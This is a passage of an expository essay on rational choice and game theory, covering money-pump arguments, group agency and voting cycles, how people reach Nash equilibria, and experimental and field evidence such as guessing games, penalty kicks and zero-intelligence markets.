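The usual reply is to restrict which differences between outcomes count. The philosopher John Broome proposed that outcomes should count as different only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. On this view, regret may justify treating two ways of winning nothing as different outcomes, but the day of the week of the draw presumably doesn't. This restores the theory's content as a standard for choices, but that content depends on a judgement about what people may reasonably care about, which the axioms don't supply.

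A researcher who only wants to describe people can impose a different restriction by fixing the description before looking at the choices that will test it. Suppose regret does explain the Allais choices. If people know they will see the winning ticket, then ticket 1 should cause the same regret in Gamble 4 as in Gamble 2, and the difference between the two pairs should disappear, which an experiment can check. Other theorists accept that the axioms exclude no behaviour and use them to organise what they learn about a person's beliefs and desires. They can still describe people with expected utility, but can't cite its fit as evidence for it.

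### Money pumps

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is that an exploiter could get anyone who violates them to pay for something they could have kept for free. Some forecasts about advanced AI also rely on this argument. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste a one-lump difference in sugar. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she likes sweet coffee.

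Suppose she has a cup with one lump. A trader lets her swap it for a cup with three lumps, then swap that for a cup with two, and finally charges her a penny to swap back to the one-lump cup. She welcomes every trade, and at the end she has her original cup and one penny less.

The argument assumes that she would pay at least a tiny amount for a cup she strictly prefers. A preference that isn't worth even the smallest sacrifice is hardly strict, so she can't easily object that she never pays for swaps. The simple version also assumes that she treats each offer as the last. If she knows the later offers, she sees that accepting two lumps leads to paying for one lump. She would rather keep three lumps, so she stops after the first swap and loses nothing.

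Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers and has the trader announce all of them in advance:

1. She can pay a penny to keep her one-lump cup and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap her cup for two lumps, which also ends the trading.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for three lumps.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take three lumps rather than keep one. At the second offer she is therefore choosing, in effect, between two lumps and three, and she would take two. So at the first offer she is choosing between two lumps and paying a penny for one lump, and she pays the penny. If she had refused all three offers, she would have the same cup for free.

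Backward reasoning often raises a further difficulty, since it can require people to trust their later judgement even after they have made a mistake. The requirement is weaker here because a rational person accepts the first offer and so never reaches the later ones.

The most disputed premise is that a choice should depend only on what still lies ahead. A resolute person could plan to refuse all three offers and then stick to the plan. But at the last offer, she would have to keep one lump even though she would prefer three. Gustafsson thinks resoluteness does not solve her problem. Others see nothing irrational in sticking to a good plan after coming to prefer something else.

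She might instead say that paying for a cup she could have kept for free is different from, and worse than, simply having the cup and a penny less. Gustafsson rejects this defence because it would excuse any sequence of choices, so the emptiness objection applies here too.

Even if all the premises hold, the argument establishes only part of transitivity. Suppose the coffee drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Her preferences violate the axiom, but she need not accept a trade between cups she likes equally. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. An earlier proposal by Gustafsson covers the remaining cases by replacing the original options with lotteries, but it needs an extra principle about how to choose between lotteries.

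The argument for independence uses a two-stage draw. Suppose a woman makes the common Allais choices. The first stage settles only whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the eleven tickets. Suppose she would take the million at this point. Before the draw, if tickets 12–100 pay nothing, she prefers the plan of gambling, because she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. She foresees that she won't carry out this plan, so she pays someone a small fee to hold her to it, even though she could have gambled without paying anyone.

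If she would take the gamble at the second stage instead, the trader only needs to make tickets 12–100 pay a million each. She prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, so she now prefers planning to take the certain million, and she pays someone to stop her from gambling.

This argument assumes that a draw in two stages is as good as a single draw with the same probabilities. It also assumes that after the first stage the person choosing ignores the risks she has already run. Somebody who cares about what might have happened has a reason to reject this second assumption. Giving something up to bind oneself is not always foolish either. Ulysses accepted the discomfort of being tied to the mast because he knew that the sirens would change his mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this was wise given his preferences, although some philosophers think that a fully rational Ulysses would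 not have needed the rope.

Money pumps show at most that people ought to obey the axioms. Textbooks often present money pumps as a reason to assume that people do obey them, which Blume and Easley call metaphysics, not science. They find it more reasonable to assume that traders are consistent in a model of a financial market, on the grounds that inconsistent traders will lose their money or have too little to affect prices. That is a factual claim, and one can test it against prices. A theory that fails to predict individuals in a laboratory could therefore still explain a market well.

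### A board, a parent and an economy

A group can violate the axioms even if every member obeys them. Suppose the three directors of Ana's bank must decide how to respond to a run.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Limit withdrawals | Borrow | Sell loans |
| **Director 2** | Borrow | Sell loans | Limit withdrawals |
| **Director 3** | Sell loans | Limit withdrawals | Borrow |

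Directors 1 and 3 prefer limiting withdrawals to borrowing. Directors 1 and 2 prefer borrowing to selling loans, and Directors 2 and 3 prefer selling loans to limiting withdrawals. So each option loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. No utility function fits the majority's preferences, because each option would need a higher utility than the one it beats, and limiting withdrawals would then need a higher utility than itself.

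The result now depends on who sets the agenda. If the board first chooses between borrowing and selling loans and then puts the winner against limiting withdrawals, it will limit withdrawals. If it votes on borrowing last, it will borrow. If the directors don't look ahead, a consultant who charges a small fee for each change of plan could lead the board through all three plans and back to the first, with a majority approving every change.

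Majority preferences can be transitive rather than cyclic, depending on what the group is deciding and what its members want. For example, if the directors are choosing a limit on withdrawals, and each likes a limit less the further it is from their own ideal, the median director's ideal beats every alternative in a majority vote.

Groups can also have good reasons to violate independence. The economist Peter Diamond gave an example in 1967, which Mark Machina later turned into a story about a mother. In one version, she has one sweet and two children, Mia and Leo. She is indifferent between giving it to Mia and giving it to Leo, but prefers tossing a coin to either. Independence requires her to find the toss equally good, since it is a half-and-half mixture of two outcomes she finds equally good. The toss's utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, so it can't be higher than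 both.

She could describe the outcomes more finely and count "Mia gets the sweet after a fair toss" as better than "Mia gets the sweet because her mother chose her". This distinction is more natural than most, since children do care about fairness. But if she keeps the original descriptions and considers only what lies ahead, then after Mia wins she faces the same choice between giving Mia the sweet and tossing a coin, and again prefers to toss. She can stop only by taking into account that Leo has already had his chance. The premise that the past is irrelevant therefore looks much less plausible here than it did with the coffee.

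Economies may violate independence for a reason unrelated to fairness. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, an online essay that credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, points out that members of an economy gain and lose influence as they prepare for different events. Suppose Ana has 60 coins and Ben has 40, and whoever has more money decides what a town builds. Ana wants a theatre and Ben wants a stadium, so the town builds a theatre. Now suppose there is also a chance of a flood, in which case the town will build neither. Ana fears the flood and pays Ben 30 coins for a promise of help if it comes. If it doesn't come, Ben has 70 coins and Ana has 30, so the town builds a stadium. Adding the same chance of a flood to both options has reversed the town's preference between them, although Ana and Ben still want the same buildings as before.

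The essay treats economies only as a possible alternative to agents with a fixed utility function. Economies get better at getting things done over time, but there is no general account of how they protect themselves against thieves or invaders. The essay adds that there is also no general account of how a mind with fixed goals stays intact.

### When a group counts as an agent

By contrast, John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant, under two conditions. The preferences of the group and of every member must obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The indifference condition means that the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. Since all of these are linear in the probabilities, the group's utility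 must be a weighted sum of the members', apart from the constant. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, the weights can be positive.

The theorem suggests a way to break the directors' cycle. Each director gives their first choice a utility of 1 and their last choice 0. Suppose Directors 1 and 2 give their second choice 0.5, while Director 3 finds limiting withdrawals nearly as good as selling loans and gives it 0.8. With equal weights, limiting withdrawals scores 1.8 and the other two options score 1.5 each. The board has a consistent ranking because the totals reflect strength of preference, which a majority vote does not count.

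But the equal weights have no basis in the directors' preferences. Director 2's utilities would describe his preferences just as well if we doubled them all, and borrowing would then win with a score of 2.5. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much each director's utility counts, so someone has to decide. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities, which directors may not do during a bank run.

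Diamond used his example to challenge the assumption that the group's preferences obey independence. If each child gets a utility of 1 with the sweet and 0 without it, the sum is 1 whether the mother picks a child or tosses a coin, so on Harsanyi's view the toss has no advantage. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that if a child resents never having had a chance, that resentment belongs in the child's utility. This answer doesn't help if the toss is fairer even when the children never learn how their mother decided.

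In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set a less demanding standard for treating a group as an agent. The group must have views about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. It doesn't need a utility function, but its views must be reasonably consistent, and voting on each question separately can make them inconsistent. Suppose the board agrees that the bank should sell loans if and only if it needs cash this week and nobody will lend it any.

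| | Does the bank need cash? | Will all lenders refuse? | Should it sell loans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for selling and a majority rejects the sale. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee complete and consistent answers to questions connected in this way if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, treats all members alike, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

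Their solution is to let the group's answer to one question depend on its answers to others. For example, the board could vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows from them. It would then sell the loans, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Someone could predict the sale from the board's reasons and its procedure, but would predict the opposite from the directors' opinions about the sale alone.

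The depositors queueing outside the bank don't meet List and Pettit's standard. Together they can close the bank, but they have no procedure for forming a common view or correcting it when it is inconsistent.

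## Equilibrium as a prediction of what people will do

Depositors queueing outside a bank have no shared utility function, so game theorists give each depositor a separate one and predict that their choices will form a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. This may explain why people stay in one, but not how they get there. Game theorists have suggested that people could reason their way to an equilibrium, that they could learn it from experience, or that a selection process could remove those who play anything else.

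### What reasoning can establish

People need to know something about others to reason about what they will do. *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (Colman, 2003) sets out the usual assumptions, which are that all players maximise expected utility given their beliefs, and that this fact and the game itself are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

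These assumptions lead to equilibrium if exactly one way of playing is rational. *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) traces the argument to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Each player can work out what the others will do, so if the result were not an equilibrium, at least one player would knowingly be passing up a better choice. But there may be more than one rational way to play.

In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what follows from common knowledge of rationality alone. They called a strategy rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other players that gives weight only to their rationalizable strategies. To find these strategies in a two-player game, one deletes every strategy that is never a best reply, then every strategy that is no longer a best reply once those are gone, and so on.

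In Ana and Ben's original game, each gets 120 if both wait and 70 if both withdraw, while a lone withdrawer gets 100 and leaves the other with 40. Neither choice is dominated, so neither can be deleted, and rationality alone does not make their beliefs match. Ana may wait because she thinks Ben expects her to wait and will therefore wait too, while Ben may withdraw because he thinks Ana expects him to withdraw and will therefore withdraw too. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, but Ana ends up with 40 and both wish they had chosen differently.

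Deletion works better in other games. Suppose the government guarantees 80 to Ben, but not to Ana, if he waits. Waiting is then better for Ben whatever Ana does. Ana can work this out, so she waits too.

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger (1995) showed that two players' beliefs form an equilibrium if the players know each other's payoffs, know that they are both rational, and know what probabilities the other assigns. For example, suppose Ana thinks that Ben will wait with probability 0.8. If Ben knows this, he can infer that she will wait, so he will wait too. But if Ana knows that he is certain she will wait, she can't still put the probability at 0.8. Only three pairs of beliefs meet these conditions: both players are certain that the other will wait, both are certain that the other will withdraw, or both put the chance that the other will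 wait at exactly 0.6, where waiting and withdrawing are equally good.

With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the players' beliefs be common knowledge and differ only because the players have different information. A bank has thousands of depositors, and a theory of bank runs mostly has to explain how they might come to know one another's beliefs.

### Learning and selection

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might be following, updates them by Bayes' rule, and chooses the best reply to them. If each player gives at least some probability to the strategies the others are actually following, their predictions eventually become accurate and their play comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

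Suppose Ana and Ben face their decision every month. Ben is 99 percent sure that Ana always does the same thing, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she alternates. If she waits in the first month and withdraws in the second, he knows that she alternates. But if he had given alternation zero probability, he could not have used Bayes' rule to work out what to believe next.

This "grain of truth" is hard to guarantee because what Ana does depends on what she believes about Ben. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that in many games, if players' beliefs cover a reasonably broad and even-handed range of strategies, their best replies will fall outside the range the others considered. Matching pennies roughly illustrates the problem. Each player shows one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If Ben prepares for every simple pattern that Ana might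 follow, he needs a strategy that can detect and exploit all of them, and that strategy may be more complicated than any Ana has prepared for.

People can also learn by repeating whatever has worked, without forming beliefs about others. Selection doesn't even require learning. As Colman explains, biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade a population in which almost everyone uses it. Every such strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. Suppose two animals each get 1 if both share food and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for neither to share, since one animal gains nothing by sharing alone. But a few sharers in a population of non-sharers do as well as the others when they meet non-sharers and better when they meet each other, so sharing spreads.

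### Many equilibria

Even if people reach an equilibrium, it may be hard to predict which one. Suppose two bakeries each decide every week whether to keep prices high or cut them.

| | Bakery 2 keeps high | Bakery 2 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery 1 keeps high** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bakery 1 cuts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the bakeries meet only once, each does better by cutting its price whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to cut. Suppose instead that after each week there is a probability δ that they will compete for another week, and that each keeps its price high until the other cuts, then cuts forever. Keeping the price high is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Cutting is worth 5 now and 1 in each later week, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). High prices are therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2. A permanent price war is also an equilibrium,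 at any δ, and taking turns to undercut each other is one if δ is at least 1/4.

The folk theorem generalises this result. If players in a repeated game care enough about the future, almost any feasible pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Equilibrium therefore rules out very little in such a game.

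The problem also arises in much simpler games. Colman and his colleagues describe a fire in which two children are trapped in one room and a third in another. Two neighbours enter by different doors, and a rescue succeeds only if both go to the same room.

| | Neighbour 2 goes to the first room | Neighbour 2 goes to the second room |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour 1 goes to the first room** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
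| **Neighbour 1 goes to the second room** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. In experiments, almost everyone chooses the equivalent of the first room. Yet going to the second room together is also an equilibrium, and the standard assumptions give neither neighbour a reason to prefer the first. The first room is the better choice for each neighbour only if the other is likely enough to go there, and the other's choice depends in the same way on what he expects his neighbour to do.

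A neighbour can't solve this by assuming that the other is equally likely to go to either room. If that assumption justified choosing the first room, the other neighbour, being rational, would reason the same way and certainly go there, so the assumption would be false. Caring about each other doesn't help either. Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that the two neighbours already get equal payoffs in every cell, so replacing each payoff with a weighted average of the two leaves the table unchanged.

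John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Harsanyi later gave up this principle because of an argument by Aumann about games like Ana and Ben's. Ana wants Ben to wait whatever she does, since his waiting raises her payoff from 40 to 120 if she waits and from 70 to 100 if she withdraws. She would therefore promise to wait even if she meant to withdraw, so Ben can't infer from her promise what she will do.

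### Thinking as a team

Theories of team reasoning offer a mentalistic explanation, in which people solve these problems by asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" Each neighbour works out that the best outcome for the pair is for both to go to the first room, and so goes there.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the idea differently. In Bacharach's theory, each player thinks as a member of the team with probability ω, and players who think this way choose the plan that is best for the team on average. Suppose Ana cares about the total she and Ben receive, and anyone who doesn't think as a team member withdraws. The total is 240 if both wait and 140 in every other case, so she should wait if there is any chance that Ben also thinks this way. If ω is only 0.1, she will usually end up with 40 when she could have had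 70 by withdrawing. In Sugden's theory, people reason as a team only if they have some assurance that the others will too, so Ana would not take this risk.

Level-k theory offers a less flattering explanation of Hi-Lo, because it assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random or by some simple rule, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level 0 chooses at random, a level-1 neighbour gets 1 on average by going to the first room and 0.5 by going to the second. Ordinary people may well use this calculation, although ideally rational players can't.

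The two theories make different predictions about the bank. If level 0 chooses at random, a level-1 Ana expects 5 more from withdrawing than from waiting, so she withdraws, and so does everyone at a higher level. But this depends heavily on what level 0 does. If people who don't think about the matter usually leave their money in the bank, a level-1 depositor should too.

Experiments have not settled whether team reasoning or level-k theory is better. Colman, Pulford and Rose gave people five games in which the best outcome for both players was not an equilibrium, and in each game a majority chose the strategy that would produce that outcome if both players chose it. Colman and Gold report that, of two experiments designed to distinguish the two theories, one supported team reasoning and the other supported level-k theory. In a later study, level-1 reasoning predicted choices best, though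 team reasoning also had some success. In another study, the results were broadly consistent with team reasoning but did not fit Bacharach's predictions about ω.

Team reasoning also leaves open when people will think as a team, and what counts as best for the team when its members' interests conflict. Some of its advocates hoped to show that identifying with a group is rational. Gold and Colman think this project faces "probably insuperable" problems and look to morality instead. To explain behaviour, the theory needs evidence about what makes people identify with a group, not a proof that doing so is rational.

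### How many steps people think

The best-known evidence for level-k theory comes from guessing games. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel asked groups of 15 to 18 people to choose a number from 0 to 100. The winner was whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. Since the average can't exceed 100, no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone realises this, no guess above 44 makes sense, and so on, until only 0 remains. The game's only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to choose 0, which players can reach by the deletion process that Bernheim and Pearce described.

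In the first round, the average guess was about 37 when the target was two-thirds of the average and about 27 when it was half. Guesses in the two-thirds game clustered near 33 and 22, which are what level-1 and level-2 players should guess if level-0 players average 50. Guesses fell over the next three rounds as people saw the results, but few reached 0. In a 1997 contest for *Financial Times* readers, the average was 18.9 and the winning number was 13, so anyone who played the equilibrium would have lost.

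A low guess could also be a hunch, so Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford (2006) designed 16 two-person guessing games in which each level of reasoning led to a different number. Of 88 participants, 43 made exactly the guesses of one type in at least seven games: 20 were level 1, 12 were level 2, three were level 3 and eight played the equilibrium. The other 45 did not fit any type so closely. Participants had to click to see each piece of information, and their clicks helped to show which calculations they were making. Choices and clicks together are much better evidence about how people think than choices alone.

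A person's level may not be a stable trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) estimated people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between a person's level in one family and their level in the other. Knowing which of two people thought further ahead in one family did not help to predict which would do so in the other.

### Changes that should not matter

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) looked for pairs of games where equilibrium predicts behaviour well in one and badly in the other. In one pair, two people each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the person who made it also gets a bonus, which the other person pays. Each does better by claiming a cent less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether the bonus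 is large or small.

With a bonus of 180 cents, nearly 80 percent of participants claimed 180. With a bonus of 5 cents, about as many claimed the maximum, and the average claim rose from 201 to 280. Participants claimed more with the small bonus because claiming too much then costs a player at most a few cents beyond what the other player's low claim would have cost anyway, while two high claims earn both players far more than the equilibrium.

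The other example is a version of matching pennies. The row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left or right. Row gets 80 for top-left or bottom-right and 40 otherwise, and Column gets the other amount. Goeree and Holt then changed only what Row gets for top-left.

| Row's payoff for top-left | Row should choose top | Row chose top | Column should choose left | Column chose left |
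|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80** | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| **320** | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| **44** | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

In equilibrium, each player has to mix their choices in the proportions that leave the other indifferent. Column's payoffs are the same in every version of the game, so Row should choose top half the time in all of them. But Row players tended to choose top when it could pay 320 and avoid it when it could pay only 44. Column players seem to have expected this, since they mostly chose the side that would stop Row from winning.

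A model called quantal response equilibrium can account for such results. It assumes that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one, and that they expect others to make similar errors. The model therefore predicts that a mistake that costs 5 cents is more common than one that costs 180 cents.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

Professional athletes come much closer to mixing as the theory predicts. In *Professionals Play Minimax*, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 penalty kicks in European football. The ball reaches the goal so quickly that the kicker and the goalkeeper effectively choose sides at the same time. Most kickers shoot better towards one side, called their natural side. The table gives the percentage of kicks scored.

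| | Keeper dives to the natural side | Keeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots to the natural side** | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| **Kicker shoots to the other side** | 95.0 | 58.3 |

If the keeper dives to the natural side with probability q, a shot to that side scores 69.9q + 92.9(1 − q) percent of the time and a shot to the other side scores 95.0q + 58.3(1 − q). These are equal when q is 0.58, and keepers dived to the natural side 57.7 percent of the time. A similar calculation predicts that kickers will choose their natural side 61.5 percent of the time, and they did so 60.0 percent of the time. Individual players also scored about equally often on both sides and switched between them without a predictable pattern. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that leading tennis players won about equally often when serving to either side, but that the players switched sides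 too often to be random.

Researchers disagree about whether athletes can apply this skill to unfamiliar games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) invited professional footballers to play card games for money in a laboratory and reported that they mixed almost as the theory predicts, while students did not. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) then tested professional footballers, poker players and bridge players and found no such skill. Wooders (2010) reanalysed the 2008 data and found that footballers who played a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the second, as if correcting their totals. He also found that the students' play was closer to the theory in this and other respects. The evidence for transfer is therefore weak. A goalkeeper may have learned how often to dive left without learning a general method for finding equilibria.

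### Thousands of games

Most of these experiments used games chosen to make a point. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) instead generated 2,416 two-player games with two options per player. They recruited 4,900 people online to play 20 games each for small bonuses, and recorded 93,460 decisions. Participants faced a new opponent in every game and got no feedback between games, so the study tested reasoning with almost no opportunity for learning.

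To compare theories, the researchers used a measure called completeness, which Drew Fudenberg and colleagues had introduced in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019):

completeness = (error of a simple baseline − error of the theory) / (error of the baseline − lowest achievable error)

A theory scores 0 if it predicts no better than the baseline, here a random guess, and 100 percent if it captures everything predictable. A neural network trained on the choices served as the estimate of the best achievable prediction. Nash equilibrium scored 22 percent, while a model that combined level-1 reasoning, noisy choice and risk aversion scored 82 percent.

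In the noisy model, the probability of choosing option A over option B is 1/(1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)])), where EU is expected utility and a smaller η means more noise. A level-1 Ana, for whom withdrawing is worth 5 more than waiting, withdraws 62 percent of the time when η is 0.1. When the researchers let a neural network adjust the noise and the depth of reasoning to each game, completeness rose to 97 percent. People made noisier choices in games that took more steps of reasoning to solve, and less noisy choices in games with an equilibrium that gave both players their highest payoff. In 500 new games, people also took longer and felt less sure of their choices when the model classed a game as complex.

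The low score for Nash equilibrium should be interpreted with care. According to the 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues, its average squared error was 0.1625, worse than the 0.0875 for random guessing, so its completeness had to be based on another measure, the share of variation between games that it explained. One reason for the large error is that equilibrium often predicts that everybody will make the same choice. If 70 percent of people choose A, a prediction of 100 percent correctly identifies what most people do, but its squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a prediction of 50 percent.

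Completeness also depends on the games and on what information the theories may use. It doesn't penalise a theory for being flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore recommends also reporting a theory's restrictiveness, and *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version that lowers the score of theories whose parameters allow many bad predictions. Zhu and colleagues fitted the noise and risk aversion in their models to data, while the standard equilibrium had no parameters to fit. But they tested the models on games they hadn't used for fitting, so flexibility alone can't explain the difference.

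### Forecasting real conflicts

A forecaster facing a real conflict has to decide what the game is, because the rules and payoffs aren't laid out as they are in a laboratory. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested whether game theorists can do this well, using descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a protest by artists and a disagreement over American football revenues. Forecasters chose the most likely decision from a list.

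Game theorists correctly forecast the decisions made in real conflicts 37 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for people using unaided judgement and 27 percent for picking at random. Other participants, mostly students, acted out the conflicts in assigned roles, and their groups reached the real decision 64 percent of the time. In the nurses' dispute, 18 of 22 groups reached it.

Green defined game theory as what game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem. That definition is sensible for a manager thinking of hiring one, but it makes the study a weak test of equilibrium itself. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists he contacted provided forecasts, and some of those who refused said game theory didn't suit the problems or they had too little information. The study also covered few conflicts, however many forecasts people made about each.

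J. Scott Armstrong, whose earlier role-playing results Green had reused, replied in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that the design, if anything, favoured the game theorists. In the cases where people with conflicting roles interacted, game theorists were right 28 percent of the time and role-players 61 percent. Green maintained in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that his commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion. His follow-up, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), covered eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Game theorists were right 31 percent of the time, students using their own judgement 32 percent and role-players 62 percent.

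Role-playing may work because people in a role argue, take offence and make concessions, which a forecaster would otherwise have to imagine. But it yields a forecast without an explanation, so if 18 groups of nurses and managers reach the same agreement, somebody still has to find out why.

The choice of game mattered most in forecasts of nuclear war. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, says that von Neumann treated the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union as a Prisoner's Dilemma that would be played only once. In that game, attacking first was the best choice whatever the other side did, and he recommended it. Neither country attacked. Field attributes the failed prediction to the assumption that both sides cared only about themselves. But a selfish country also has reason to hold back if it expects enough enemy missiles to survive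 its attack and destroy it in return, in which case the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. The absence of an attack is therefore clearer evidence against von Neumann's choice of game than against equilibrium.

### Where equilibrium predicts well

Penalty takers and goalkeepers have practised the same simple game for years, they see the result at once, and their mistakes lead to missed or conceded goals. Goeree and Holt's participants had no such practice, but when the bonus was large, most of them played the equilibrium anyway because deviating from it was expensive. Green cites research by Ghemawat and McGahan on the electrical industry, which similarly suggested that game theory is most likely to forecast well when there are few competitors who know each other and compete repeatedly. But repetition also creates more equilibria, so a forecaster still needs to know the industry's history.

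Equilibrium can also predict a group's total behaviour better than the behaviour of its individual members. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman described in 1988, people decided simultaneously whether to enter a market that was profitable only if not too many others entered. The number of entrants was close to the equilibrium from the start, although nobody could communicate. Kahneman wrote that to a psychologist it looked like magic. Later experiments found similar totals even though individuals did not randomise their choices as the theory requires. Some entered too often and others too rarely, and these errors largely cancelled out.

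Östling, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Game Theory in the Field*, found something similar in a Swedish lottery with about 54,000 entries a day, won by whoever picked the lowest number that no one else had chosen. In equilibrium, almost all entries would be spread fairly evenly over the numbers up to about 5,500. At first people chose very low numbers and high numbers too often, but over seven weeks their choices moved much closer to the equilibrium. Few of them could have calculated the equilibrium, but they could see each day's winning number.

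Most depositors never experience a bank run, so they can't learn from practice. Their errors may not cancel out either, because each withdrawal gives other depositors a reason to withdraw too, whereas each extra entrant in the market-entry game gives the others a reason to stay out.

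## Collective patterns produced without strategic reasoning

The people in Kahneman's market-entry experiment and the Swedish lottery came close to equilibrium without calculating it, but they could think about what others might do. To find out how much thinking a collective pattern requires, researchers have built models whose participants do almost none. If the pattern still appears, reasoning isn't necessary to produce it, although real people may produce it by reasoning.

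### Traders who bid at random

In a continuous double auction, buyers can announce a bid at any time and sellers can announce an asking price. When a bid meets or exceeds an asking price, the two trade at whichever price came first. Suppose three buyers value a sack of flour at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers can each supply one at a cost of 2, 5 and 9. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The total gain is largest, at 11, if the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. If instead the first buyer trades with the third seller, the second buyer with the second seller and the third buyer with the first seller, the total is only 6, although nobody has made a loss. Economists call the share of possible gains that traders achieve the market's allocative efficiency, here about 55 percent.

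In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith found that people trading in such auctions soon settle near one price and achieve almost all the possible gains. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people with programs that did not remember, learn or try to make a profit. The programs named prices at random, but a budget constraint prevented buyers from bidding more than their value and sellers from asking for less than their cost. This constraint was enough for the programs to achieve close to 100 percent of the possible gains.

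Random bids can have this effect in the flour market. Suppose the lowest asking price is 6. The first buyer picks a random number between 0 and 10, so she has a 40 percent chance of bidding enough. The second picks one between 0 and 8 and has a 25 percent chance, and the third has no chance. The flour therefore tends to go to those who value it most, though nobody intends this. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

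A small change in that structure can make the market much less efficient. Gode and Sunder's auction cancelled all outstanding bids and asking prices after each trade, which they described as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated 500 markets of 200 random traders with this rule and 500 without it. Average efficiency was 91 percent with the rule and 50 percent without it. A buyer who values flour at 10 but happens to bid 1 is stuck with that bid unless the rule cancels it and lets her bid again. Human buyers need the rule less because they can notice that a bid is too low and raise it.

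Gjerstad and Shachat raise two further objections in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. The first is that prices in the random markets never stabilize. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 in those markets, 1.70 with human traders, and 1.74 with programs that used recent trades to estimate how likely each price was to be accepted and then chose the price with the highest expected gain. Stable prices therefore seem to require some learning, but much less than full strategic reasoning.

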